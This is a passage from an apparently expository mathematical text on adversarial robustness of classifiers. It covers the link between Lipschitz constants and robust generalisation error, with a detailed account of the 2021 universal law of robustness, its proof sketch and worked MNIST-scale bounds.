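# Worst-case adversarial robustness and robust generalisation error: can one theory cover both?

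## Training error, worst-case robustness and robust generalisation error

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep its outputs correct when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs. Most research on it concerns neural networks that classify images, where the failure is easy to produce. An attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts that a person would hardly notice, and a network that had recognised the object now assigns it to the wrong class. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) lists the limits that experimenters usually set on these changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, each pixel can change by up to 0.1 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and by up to 0.031 (about 8 of the 255 brightness steps) for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour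 photographs. Good accuracy on ordinary test images does not protect a network from these attacks. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the same point about safety arguments in general, that average-case behaviour gives little assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare, unsafe states.

Researchers commonly measure robustness in two ways. A theorist may use the Lipschitz constant, which is the greatest rate at which a network's output can change with its input, anywhere in the input space. An experimenter is more likely to attack a large set of new examples and average the resulting errors, which gives an estimate of the robust generalisation error. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a theorem about the Lipschitz constant of models that fit noisy data very closely, then compared it with experiments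 that report robust generalisation error. They left open how the two quantities relate. Much of the difficulty comes from definitions that are easy to confuse, so this section states them exactly.

### Errors on the training set and on new data

Suppose a distribution $P$ produces pairs $(x,y)$, where the input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers and the label $y$ is a number between $-1$ and $1$. The training set consists of $n$ such pairs, drawn independently. A model $f$ with $p$ adjustable parameters turns each input into a number, also between $-1$ and $1$. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, measure each mistake by its square, as Bubeck and Sellke do, and their notation is convenient. The clean training error and the clean test error are

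$$\hat R_0(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (f(x_i)-y_i)^2,\qquad R_0(f)=\mathbb E\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big].$$

Now let an attacker move every input by a distance of at most $\rho$, the perturbation radius, and let the attacker always pick the move that does the most damage. The robust training error and the robust generalisation error are

$$\hat R_\rho(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_{\|\tilde x-x_i\|\le\rho}(f(\tilde x)-y_i)^2,\qquad R_\rho(f)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{\|\tilde x-x\|\le\rho}(f(\tilde x)-y)^2\Big].$$

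The supremum is the largest value that the loss takes, or comes arbitrarily close to, within the ball of radius $\rho$ around the input. The label stays fixed because the attacker alters only the picture of the object. When $\rho=0$, the robust errors equal the clean errors. For any larger $\rho$ they are at least as large, because the attacker can always leave an input unchanged.

The robust generalisation gap is the difference $R_\rho(f)-\hat R_\rho(f)$. Training acts only on $\hat R_\rho$, while a user of the model cares about $R_\rho$, so the gap measures how much the robust training error understates the robust error on new data. A small gap doesn't imply a small robust error. If all labels are $\pm1$, a model that outputs 0 for every input has error 1 on the training set and on new data, with or without an attacker, so its gap is zero.

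Classification experiments usually count mistakes instead of using squared error. An example counts as a mistake if any point within $\rho$ of it receives the wrong class. Most researchers call the proportion of remaining examples robust accuracy, though Yang and colleagues call it "astuteness". It equals one minus the robust error under a loss that is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one.

Some error may be unavoidable, because the inputs need not determine the labels. Write $g(x)=\mathbb E[y\mid x]$ for the average label at $x$. The noise level is the part of the labels' variance that remains once the input is known,

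$$\sigma^2=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)\big],$$

and expanding the square gives $R_0(f)=\sigma^2+\mathbb E[(f(x)-g(x))^2]$. So no model has a clean test error below $\sigma^2$, and since the robust error is at least the clean one, no model has a robust generalisation error below $\sigma^2$ either. For example, if the true label is $\pm1$ and a careless annotator flips 5% of the labels at random, then $\sigma^2=4\times0.05\times0.95=0.19$. The best predictor outputs $0.9$ or $-0.9$, hedging slightly against the flips.

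The training error has no such floor. A model with enough parameters can reproduce all $n$ labels, including the flipped ones, and reduce $\hat R_0$ to zero while its error on new data stays at 0.19 or above. Fitting below the noise level means $\hat R_0(f)\le\sigma^2-\varepsilon$ for some positive $\varepsilon$. Unless the sample is unusually favourable, a model can achieve this only by memorising part of the noise.

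### The Lipschitz constant, and two meanings of "worst case"

The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is

$$L=\sup_{u\neq v}\frac{|f(u)-f(v)|}{\|u-v\|},$$

where $u$ and $v$ range over the whole input space. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, recalls the textbook fact that for a differentiable function on a convex domain, $L$ equals the largest length that the gradient takes or approaches anywhere: it is the steepest slope. The function $3x$ has $L=3$, a constant function has $L=0$, and a function with a jump has $L=\infty$. When one function feeds into another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of the two constants, so multiplying through the layers of a network gives an upper bound on its $L$. The exact value is much harder to compute for deep networks.

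People call both $L$ and $R_\rho$ worst-case quantities, which causes a lot of confusion. $R_\rho$ takes the worst case over perturbations of each input, then averages over inputs. A model can therefore fail completely on one input in a thousand and still have a small $R_\rho$, and its behaviour in regions farther than $\rho$ from any data has no effect. $L$ is a worst case over the entire input space, with no averaging, so a single steep spot makes it large even if no example ever falls near that spot.

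They differ in two further respects. The definition of $L$ does not involve the labels, so a smooth function can still be wrong on every input. It does not involve the perturbation radius $\rho$ either. A steep slope over a distance of one millionth affects $L$ as much as the same slope over a distance of $\rho$, but an attacker with radius $\rho$ gains nothing from a steep slope that changes the output only slightly.

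Bubeck and Sellke point out that their law would lose its content if $L$ were the average slope over the data instead of the maximum, because a function can pass through all the training labels while its average squared slope is exponentially small. Such a function can be nearly flat almost everywhere and steep only in a negligible share of the space. Yang and colleagues use a less drastic alternative, the local Lipschitz constant, which limits the rate of change only between a data point and the points within some radius of it. This constant ignores steep spots far from the data, but it differs from the $L$ in the 2021 law.

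### Rademacher complexity

Training chooses $f$ using the training set, which complicates comparing its error there with its error on new data. For a function fixed in advance, the average loss over $n$ examples is close to the expected loss by the law of large numbers. This argument fails for a function chosen because it does well on those same examples. The usual remedy is to bound the difference between average and expected loss for every function in the class at once, and the bound is looser for more flexible classes.

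Rademacher complexity measures that flexibility. Take a class $\mathcal G$ of functions and a sample $z_1,\dots,z_n$, toss a fair coin for each example to get signs $\xi_i=\pm1$, and see how well the best function in the class lines up with the coin tosses:

$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i\,g(z_i)\Big].$$

A class with only one function has complexity 0, since a fixed function agrees and disagrees with random signs equally often on average. A class of $\pm1$-valued functions that can produce every pattern of signs on the sample has complexity 1.

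What makes this useful is a standard bound. When the functions take values between 0 and 4, as squared losses do if both $f$ and $y$ lie in $[-1,1]$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $g$ in the class satisfies

$$\mathbb E[g(z)]-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g(z_i)\ \le\ 2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)+4\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof replaces the expectation with the average over a second, imaginary sample. The two samples have the same distribution, so swapping their $i$-th examples with probability 1/2 changes nothing on average, and the difference between the samples becomes a sum with random signs. Each sample contributes one copy of the complexity, which gives the factor 2. The last term allows for an unlucky training set. With the 60,000 images of MNIST and $\delta=0.01$ it is about 0.025, so for large samples the complexity usually matters most.

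If $\mathcal G$ consists of the clean losses of all models in some class, this bounds how far clean test error can exceed clean training error. If it consists of the robust losses, with the supremum over the ball inside each $g$, it bounds the robust generalisation gap. Both bounds apply to the whole class, so they are large when the class includes functions that memorise noise, even if training selects a function with a small gap.

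### How the question arose

Bubeck and Sellke's law gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant $L$ of any function, from a class with $p$ parameters, that fits the training data below the noise level; the bound falls as $p$ grows. The law therefore connects the clean training error $\hat R_0$ with $L$. To check its relevance to practice, they looked at experiments published by Madry and colleagues in 2018, in which networks of several sizes were trained on MNIST to resist attack. Robust accuracy on test images jumped from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at around 200,000 parameters. This accuracy is a form of $R_\rho$, which does not occur in the law, although the jump looks like the sort of effect the law predicts.

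Bubeck and Sellke acknowledged this mismatch. They called the interplay of training error, Lipschitz constant and robust generalisation error "a fantastic open problem", and for their comparison they assumed that a small robust generalisation error should imply a small training error and a small Lipschitz constant. They described the comparison as highly speculative, so this assumption is a working hypothesis. Their reading of the experiments depends on it, because without it a network's robust accuracy is no evidence that the network has the small $L$ for which the law requires many parameters.

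Another mismatch is that the law uses Euclidean distance, while the MNIST attacks cap the change in each pixel separately. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an attack that changes each by 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$. Bubeck and Sellke expected a version of the law to hold for per-pixel distances too, but did not prove one.

The law assumes a training error below $\sigma^2$, and an ideally robust model can fail to meet that condition. A small $R_\rho$ forces a small $R_0$, and training error is usually lower than test error, so a robust model will usually have a small training error, but not necessarily one below $\sigma^2$. Suppose the average-label function $g$ is flat within $\rho$ of all the data. Its robust generalisation error is then exactly $\sigma^2$, the best possible, and its training error is also about $\sigma^2$. It has memorised nothing,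 and the law does not apply to it. Bubeck and Sellke seem to have seen this, since they remark that one could escape the law's conclusion by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level.

### A test in one dimension

The part about the Lipschitz constant is easier to check, because one counterexample with one-dimensional inputs is enough. Suppose inputs in $[0,0.3]$ have label $-1$, inputs in $[0.7,1]$ have label $+1$, and $\rho=0.1$. The attacker can push inputs of the lower class up to at most 0.4 and inputs of the upper class down to at least 0.6, so no input can end up strictly between 0.4 and 0.6.

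A function that equals $-1$ below 0.5 and $+1$ from 0.5 upwards gives the right value at every point the attacker can reach, so its robust error is zero on both the training set and new data. Its Lipschitz constant is infinite because its output jumps by 2 at 0.5. The constant function 0 has $L=0$ but a squared error of 1 everywhere. A ramp that stays at $-1$ up to 0.4, rises linearly to $+1$ at 0.6 and stays there also has zero robust error, with $L=2/0.2=10$.

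So zero robust error is compatible with $L=10$, $L=\infty$ and every value in between, because the climb can be as narrow as one likes. If it spans an interval of width 0.001, $L$ is 2,000. This answers the objection that real networks are continuous and cannot jump. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures (2019)* contains essentially the same example, with two training points of different classes and a boundary halfway between them.

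If the robust error only has to be small, not zero, the function can also be steep outside the gap between the classes. For example, multiplying the ramp by 0.99 and adding $0.01\sin(10^6x)$ gives a function whose robust error is at most $0.02^2=0.0004$, but whose slope reaches about 10,000 in the middle of the data. The ripples are too shallow to help an attacker, but their full slope counts towards $L$.

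The assumption still fails when the labels are noisy. If 5% of the labels are flipped at random and the function jumps from $-0.9$ to $0.9$ at 0.5, its robust generalisation error is 0.19. This equals the noise level, so no function can have a lower error, but $L$ is infinite.

What does follow from zero robust error is the existence of a well-behaved alternative. Let $A$ be the set of inputs with label $-1$, let $B$ be the set with label $+1$, and let $\Delta$ be the distance between them. Write $A_\rho$ for all points within $\rho$ of $A$, and $B_\rho$ likewise. If some function has zero robust error, it equals $-1$ on $A_\rho$ and $+1$ on $B_\rho$, so these sets cannot overlap. The distance between them is $\Delta-2\rho$. Provided that this is positive, the function

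$$h(x)=-1+2\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,A_\rho)}{\Delta-2\rho}\Big)$$

equals $-1$ on $A_\rho$ and $+1$ on $B_\rho$, and so has zero robust error as well. The distance to a set changes no faster than the point moves, which gives $h$ a Lipschitz constant of

$$L=\frac{2}{\Delta-2\rho}.$$

In the example, $\Delta=0.4$, $\rho=0.1$, and $h$ is the ramp with $L=10$. No function with zero robust error can have a smaller $L$, because its output has to change by 2 across a gap of width $\Delta-2\rho$. Contrary to the assumption, zero robust squared error implies a lower bound on $L$ but no upper bound. The lower bound increases with the perturbation radius. At $\rho=0.19$ the gap shrinks to 0.02, so every function with zero robust error has $L\ge100$.

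Yang and colleagues tested whether such a function can exist for real data. For four image sets, they computed the smallest distance between any two training images of different classes, where distance means the largest difference in any single pixel. The last column below shows the formula's result for their figures when the task is to tell one class from all the others.

| Data set | Usual $\rho$ | Smallest distance between classes | $2/(\Delta-2\rho)$ |
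|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | about 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | about 13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | about 60 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | about 12 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the distances hold only after a handful of images are removed, some of them duplicates with conflicting labels and others very noisy. So on each dataset, some function with a moderate Lipschitz constant has zero robust training error. Yang and colleagues found that test images lie at similar distances from training images of other classes, which makes it plausible that a similar function would do well on new data. They acknowledge that a finite sample cannot settle this for the whole distribution.

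The argument shows only that such functions exist. Training selects one of the many functions with a low robust error, and the argument gives no reason to expect that function to be $h$. To infer that a particular network has a small $L$ from its small $R_\rho$, we would need to know that its training procedure favours gentle slopes over steep ones where both give the same loss.

### What a small Lipschitz constant does guarantee

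In the opposite direction there is an implication that always holds. More and colleagues prove it in a few lines. Take a training example $(x_i,y_i)$ and let the attacker move the input to some $\tilde x$ within distance $\rho$. The output changes by at most $L\rho$, so by the triangle inequality

$$|f(\tilde x)-y_i|\ \le\ |f(x_i)-y_i|+L\rho .$$

The right-hand side does not depend on which $\tilde x$ the attacker chose, so it also covers the worst choice. Write $a_i=|f(x_i)-y_i|$ for the clean mistake, square both sides and average over the training set:

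$$\hat R_\rho(f)\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (a_i+L\rho)^2=\hat R_0(f)+2L\rho\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n a_i+L^2\rho^2 .$$

The average of the $a_i$ is at most the square root of the average of their squares (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and that square root is $\sqrt{\hat R_0(f)}$. Hence

$$\hat R_\rho(f)\ \le\ \Big(\sqrt{\hat R_0(f)}+L\rho\Big)^2 .$$

The same steps work with expectations in place of averages over the training set, so $R_\rho(f)\le(\sqrt{R_0(f)}+L\rho)^2$ on new data. A model with a small clean error and a small $L\rho$ therefore has a small robust error. Both conditions are necessary. For example, the constant function 0 has $L=0$, but its clean error, and therefore its robust error, can be large. Neither version of the inequality bounds error on new data by training error, because each compares clean and robust error on the same examples. The generalisation gap must be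 bounded separately.

How tight the bound is depends on the function. For the straight line $f(x)=x-0.5$ on the one-dimensional data, with inputs spread evenly over the two intervals, the clean error is 0.43. The bound on the robust error is $(\sqrt{0.43}+0.1)^2\approx0.571$, and the true robust error is 0.570. For the ramp, the bound is $(0+10\times0.1)^2=1$, but the true robust error is 0. The bound is nearly exact for the line because its slope is 1 everywhere, so an attacker can exploit it at every input. It is loose for the ramp because the ramp is sloped only where no attack can reach.

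For images, the bound is often vacuous. Squared loss is at most 4 when outputs and labels lie in $[-1,1]$, so the inequality holds trivially once $L\rho$ reaches 2. The MNIST attack can move an image a Euclidean distance of 2.8, and at that radius the bound is informative only if $L$ is below about 0.7 in pixel units.

### Scores, decisions and the scale of L

So far the output has been a number that should match the label. A classifier instead computes a score and keeps only the sign, or computes one score per class and picks the largest. Its decision takes one of finitely many values, and *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks (2022)* includes a short proof that a classifier on a connected input space is continuous only if it gives every input the same class. The decisions of any useful classifier are therefore discontinuous, so its Lipschitz constant $L$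 has to be measured on the scores.

The scores, however, have no natural scale. Multiplying them all by a positive number $c$ changes $L$ to $cL$ but leaves every decision the same. For example, dividing the ramp by 100 lowers its Lipschitz constant from 10 to 0.1 without making any decision more or less robust. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) object to applying the 2021 law to classifiers because this rescaling means the score function's Lipschitz constant need not reflect the geometry of the decision boundary.

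A proposition in *Pay attention to your loss (2021)* extends the objection. For any two-class classifier whose classes each occupy a closed set of inputs, there is a function with Lipschitz constant 1 whose sign gives the same decision on all of those inputs, however intricate the boundary. Requiring $L\le1$ therefore does not restrict the decisions at all. In the one-dimensional example, $f(x)=x-0.5$ is such a function. It classifies every input correctly, even under any attack with a radius below 0.2, but its squared error is high, at 0.43.

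Squared error removes this freedom because the labels $\pm1$ fix the scale. For example, dividing the ramp by 100 raises its error from 0 to 0.98. This is presumably why Bubeck and Sellke judged regression much better suited than classification to Lipschitz constants. But the experiments they wanted to explain measure how many decisions remain unchanged under attack, which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

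For classifiers, a Lipschitz bound $L$ is meaningful only relative to the size of the scores. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems (2025)* defines the margin at an input as the highest class score minus the second highest. If every class score has Lipschitz constant at most $L$, moving the input a distance $t$ lowers the top score by at most $Lt$ and raises any other score by at most $Lt$, so the decision cannot change within a distance of the margin divided by $2L$. If the classifier instead uses the sign of a single score $f(x)$, this distance is $|f(x)|/L$. Multiplying the scores by a positive constant $c$ multiplies both the margin and $L$ by $c$, so their ratio does not change.

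Even this ratio is only a lower bound on the true distance to the decision boundary. At the input 0.3, the ramp has a score of $-1$ and $L=10$, so the ratio guarantees that the decision will not change within a distance of 0.1, although the boundary is 0.2 away. The line $x-0.5$ makes the same decision as the ramp at every input, but its score at 0.3 is $-0.2$ and $L=1$, so its ratio equals the true distance of 0.2.

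## The 2021 universal law of robustness

Under squared error, which fixes the scale of a model's outputs, the smallest possible Lipschitz constant $L$ depends on how closely the model fits its training set. Just as solving $n$ equations usually takes $n$ unknowns, a model with roughly $n$ parameters can usually reproduce $n$ labels, including wrong ones. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, for a broad class of data distributions, reproducing the labels with a small $L$ takes about $d$ times as many parameters.

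### The two-layer conjecture

The idea began with two-layer neural networks, which compute

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

Each of the $k$ terms is a neuron. The numbers $a_j$ and $b_j$ and the vectors $w_j$ are the parameters, and $\psi$ is a fixed function called the activation, most often the ReLU, $\psi(t)=\max(t,0)$. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, considered inputs spread uniformly over the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, with labels $\pm1$ chosen by coin toss. Such labels have no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising. The conjecture was that, with high probability, every network with $k$ neurons that fits all $n$ labels satisfies

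$$L\ \ge\ c_0\sqrt{\frac nk}$$

for some universal constant $c_0>0$. About $n/d$ neurons are enough to memorise random labels. If the conjecture holds, a network that small has an $L$ of order at least $\sqrt d$, and bringing $L$ down to a constant takes about one neuron per training example. Since each neuron has about $d$ parameters, $p\approx kd$ and the conjectured bound is of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

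The case where $n$ is close to $d$ shows why network size should matter. If each example labelled $+1$ is paired with one labelled $-1$, the output has to change by 2 between the members of a pair. But the output of a network with $k$ neurons depends only on the $k$ numbers $w_j\cdot x$, and so only on the input's projection onto a $k$-dimensional subspace. In a typical such subspace, the two projected points are only about $\sqrt{2k/d}$ apart, so the slope between them must be about $\sqrt{2d/k}$. Training can lead to a subspace that suits the data, but Bubeck and colleagues showed that no choice of subspace reduces the required slope by more than a constant factor. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, the same argument still gives only $\sqrt{d/k}$, which is weaker than the conjectured bound.

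They also proved the bound for some polynomial activations, and proved a version that replaces $L$ with the product of the norms of the two weight layers, which is never smaller than $L$ when the activation's slope is at most 1. The rest of the evidence came from experiments on ReLU networks trained on 10,000 examples with random labels, with $d$ varied from 10 to 5,000. With $k=n$ the steepest slope they found stayed roughly constant, and with $k=10n/d$ it grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt d$, as the conjecture predicts. They measured the slope only at 1,000 random points, so the true $L$ of these networks may be larger.

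### The theorem and its conditions

Bubeck and Sellke replaced the two-layer network with any class of functions $f_w$, each determined by a list $w$ of $p$ real numbers. Their theorem places conditions on the class, the inputs and the labels.

The law requires that any two parameter vectors in the class lie within a distance $W$ of each other, and that moving from $w$ to $w'$ changes the output by at most $J\|w-w'\|$ at every input. Both $W$ and $J$ can be large, because only their logarithms affect the result.

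The distribution of the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, or be a mixture of a limited number of distributions that do.

The label noise level $\sigma^2$ must be positive. Without noise, the true labelling might be a smooth function in a small class, so no lower bound on the size of the class could hold.

Under these conditions, with high probability over the training set, every function in the class satisfies

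$$\hat R_0(f)\le\sigma^2-\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad L\ \ge\ \tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right).$$

The symbol $\tilde\Omega$ means "at least of this order, up to constants and logarithms". In the formal version, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma\sqrt{C\,c}}\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p\,\log(1+60WJ/\varepsilon)+\log(4/\delta)}},$$

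where $C$ is an absolute constant and $c$ describes how strongly the inputs concentrate. The formal version also requires $n\varepsilon^2\ge10^4M\log(8M/\delta)$ for a mixture of $M$ distributions, and a dimension $d$ that is large compared with $cL^2\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$. If the condition on $d$ fails, the bound still holds without the $\sigma$ in the denominator.

"Universal" refers to the range of function classes the theorem covers, which includes deep networks of any fixed architecture and models that are not neural networks. The theorem applies however training chose the function. It does not cover every data distribution, because it assumes isoperimetry, which is a real restriction. The law is unrelated to the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem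 instead rules out functions that are small, smooth and fitted to noise all at once.

The function class has to be fixed before the data are drawn. Otherwise one could choose a smooth function that fits the training set and call it a class with no parameters. Bubeck and Sellke also considered networks with $p$ possible weights of which at most $s$ are non-zero, which covers very large networks compressed after training by deleting most of their weights. Their bound for these has $s$ in place of $p$, with an extra factor of $p$ inside the logarithm, so being able to choose which weights to keep helps very little unless the original network was exponentially large.

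### Isoperimetry

A distribution satisfies $c$-isoperimetry if, for every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ and every $t\ge0$,

$$\mathbb P\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\,\big]\ \le\ 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2c\,L^2}\right).$$

A smooth function of such an input almost always takes a value close to its average. Suppose $c=1$ and $d=784$, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. A function with $L=1$ then differs from its average by 0.2 or more with probability at most about 3 in 10 million. With $L=10$ the inequality is much weaker, and the function could differ from its average by 1 or more on up to 4% of inputs.

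A function with $L=1$ can still take different values at different points of the sphere. The first coordinate $x_1$, for example, runs from $-1$ to $1$. But the squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, or 0.036 when $d=784$. A random input therefore almost never has $x_1$ near 1.

Gaussian inputs with variance $1/d$ in each coordinate satisfy the condition with $c=1$. Bubeck and Sellke also list uniform distributions on spheres and suitably scaled cubes as examples. The condition also holds on some curved surfaces inside the input space, with the dimension of the surface in place of $d$. This matters for images, which probably occupy a small, much lower-dimensional part of the space of all pixel patterns.

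Data with distinct classes usually violate the condition as it stands. If half the inputs form one cluster and half another, a smooth function can equal $-1$ on the first and $+1$ on the second, so it is never close to its average of 0. The theorem therefore allows mixtures. A smooth function must still be nearly constant within each cluster, so it can separate the clusters but cannot easily fit noise inside one. The theorem has to limit the number of clusters because any training set can be treated as $n$ single-point clusters, and every function is constant on a single point.

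### How the proof works

Write $z_i=y_i-g(x_i)$ for the noise in the $i$-th label, where $g(x)$ is again the average label at $x$. Expanding the square gives

$$\hat R_0(f)=\frac1n\sum_i z_i^2+\frac2n\sum_i z_i\,g(x_i)-\frac2n\sum_i z_i f(x_i)+\frac1n\sum_i\big(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\big)^2 .$$

For large $n$ the first term is close to $\sigma^2$ and the second is close to 0, whatever $f$ is. The last term is never negative. Only the third term can therefore bring the training error well below $\sigma^2$, and for that the outputs of $f$ must correlate with the noise. Allowing for the fluctuations of the first two terms, Bubeck and Sellke show that $\hat R_0(f)\le\sigma^2-\varepsilon$ forces

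$$\frac1n\sum_i z_i f(x_i)\ \ge\ \frac\varepsilon4 .$$

Now fix one function $f$ before drawing the data and ask how likely this is. The answer is easiest to see when the labels are coin tosses and $f$ fits them exactly. Then $f$ equals $+1$ at about half the inputs and $-1$ at the other half. Its average is at least 1 away from one of these values, so isoperimetry says that a random input produces that value with probability at most $2\exp(-d/(2cL^2))$. About $n/2$ independent inputs have to produce it, which makes the probability of a perfect fit roughly $\exp(-nd/L^2)$, ignoring constants in the exponent. For approximate fits the corresponding inequality is

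$$\mathbb P\left[\frac1n\sum_i z_i\big(f(x_i)-\mathbb Ef\big)\ge\frac\varepsilon8\right]\ \le\ 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2nd}{10^4\,c\,L^2}\right).$$

The constant part of $f$ contributes only $\mathbb Ef$ times the average noise, which is small for large $n$.

The factor $d$ in this exponent comes from isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) uses a similar argument for arbitrary distributions on a bounded region. Smooth functions need not concentrate as strongly in that setting, and the factor disappears from both the exponent and the final bound.

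Training can search the whole class, of course, so a statement about one fixed function is not enough. If the class had $N$ functions, all with Lipschitz constant at most $L$, the probability that at least one of them fits would be at most the sum of the individual probabilities, or about

$$N\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2nd}{10^4\,c\,L^2}\right)=\exp\!\left(\log N-\frac{\varepsilon^2nd}{10^4\,c\,L^2}\right).$$

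This is tiny unless $L$ is at least of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{nd/(c\log N)}$.

A class with real-valued parameters is infinite, so Bubeck and Sellke approximate it with a net, a finite set of functions such that every function in the class with Lipschitz constant at most $L$ lies within $\varepsilon/8$ of a member of the net at every input. Replacing a function with a nearby member of the net changes the squared error by at most $\varepsilon/2$, so if the function fits $\varepsilon$ below the noise level, its replacement still fits at least $\varepsilon/2$ below it. The net needs at most $(1+60WJ/\varepsilon)^p$ functions, so $\log N$ is at most $p$ times a logarithm, which is how the number of parameters enters the law. As a rough example, if each parameter had a thousand distinguishable settings, there would be $1000^p$ functions and $\log N$ would be about $6.9p$.

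The remaining factor $1/\sigma$ is a refinement for labels with little noise. When $\sigma$ is small, the $z_i$ are small, so a function has to follow them more closely to gain the same $\varepsilon$.

### The bound for 60,000 images

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so $nd=47{,}040{,}000$. Without constants, logarithms and the factor $\varepsilon/\sigma$, the bound on $L$ falls with the number of parameters as follows.

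| Parameters $p$ | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ |
|---|---|
| 60,000 (one per image) | 28 |
| 600,000 | 8.9 |
| 6,000,000 | 2.8 |
| about 47 million ($nd$) | 1 |

A hundredfold increase in size lowers the bound by a factor of ten.

The factor $\varepsilon/\sigma$ depends on how much of the noise the model has memorised. With 5% of $\pm1$ labels flipped, as in the earlier example, $\sigma^2=0.19$. A model that reproduces every label has $\varepsilon=\sigma^2$, so $\varepsilon/\sigma=\sigma\approx0.44$. At 600,000 parameters, this factor lowers the bound from 8.9 to about 3.9. A model with a training error of 0.18 has $\varepsilon=0.01$, so its bound is about 0.2.

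These numbers show how the bound scales and should not be read as guarantees. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proved a version with every constant explicit, in which the bound is

$$L\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{c\,Q}},\qquad Q=p\log\frac{48WJ}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{16}{\delta},$$

provided that $n\varepsilon^2\ge4096\log(16/\delta)$. For $n=60{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$ this condition requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least 0.71, which rules out the example with 5% of labels flipped. Even for pure coin-toss labels with $\varepsilon=1$ and $c=1$, the bound at 600,000 parameters is below 0.01. Any function that equals $+1$ at one point of the unit sphere and $-1$ at another already has $L\ge1$, since the two points are at most 2 apart. At this sample size Peter's bound improves on that trivial one only for classes with fewer than 50 parameters.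 He did not try to optimise the constants, so a sharper proof might do much better.

The bound on $L$ also depends on the scale of the inputs. The standard examples of isoperimetry with $c$ near 1 have inputs of length about 1. Multiplying all inputs by 10 multiplies $c$ by 100 and divides the bound on $L$ by 10, but it also makes the distances an attacker has to cover ten times longer. The right value of $d$ is uncertain too. In their rough estimates for MNIST and ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke used an effective dimension well below the number of pixels.

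### Local bumps nearly reach the bound

A lower bound could be far too pessimistic or far too generous. Bubeck and Sellke checked this one by constructing functions that come close to it. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always at least 1 apart, provided that $n$ grows no faster than some power of $d$. It is therefore possible to put a separate bump at each training input, with the height given by its label. With cones of radius 1/2, for example, the function is

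$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\max\big(0,\ 1-2\|x-x_i\|\big).$$

The cones do not overlap, so $f$ reproduces every label, and its slope never exceeds 2. Specifying $f$ takes the $d$ coordinates and the label of each of the $n$ examples, or $n(d+1)$ parameters in total. Under the law, a constant $L$ requires about $nd$ parameters, and this function shows that about $nd$ are enough.

A class with fewer parameters can store less about each input. If $p=6{,}000{,}000$ in the MNIST-sized example, there are 100 parameters per input, so the construction projects the inputs onto a fixed 100-dimensional subspace and builds the bumps there. Projection shrinks the distances between points to about $\sqrt{100/784}\approx0.36$ of their original length, so the bumps must be $\sqrt{nd/p}=2.8$ times steeper. In general, the construction gives an $L$ of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$ for all $p$ from about $n\log n$ up to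 $nd$. The law therefore has the right dependence on $n$, $d$ and $p$ when the class may contain any functions.

For two-layer networks less is known. With one ReLU neuron per example, Bubeck and colleagues used the function

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n 10\,y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i\cdot x-0.9).$$

Each neuron is active only on a small cap of the sphere around its own example, and $L$ is at most 10 on the sphere. With fewer neurons, each one serves a group of examples with the same label, which gives an $L$ of order $(n/k)\log d$, larger than the conjectured $\sqrt{n/k}$. Another construction, near the smallest workable size, does reach $\sqrt{n/k}$, but it uses polynomial activations, fits the data only approximately and works only for certain $n$. It is still open whether networks of intermediate width can reach $\sqrt{n/k}$.

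### Depth and the size of the weights

For a deep network the parameter-sensitivity $J$ can grow exponentially with the number of layers $D$, because a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones. The law contains $\log J$, so the exponential becomes a factor of $D$:

$$L\ \ge\ \tilde\Omega\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{nd}{Dp}}\right).$$

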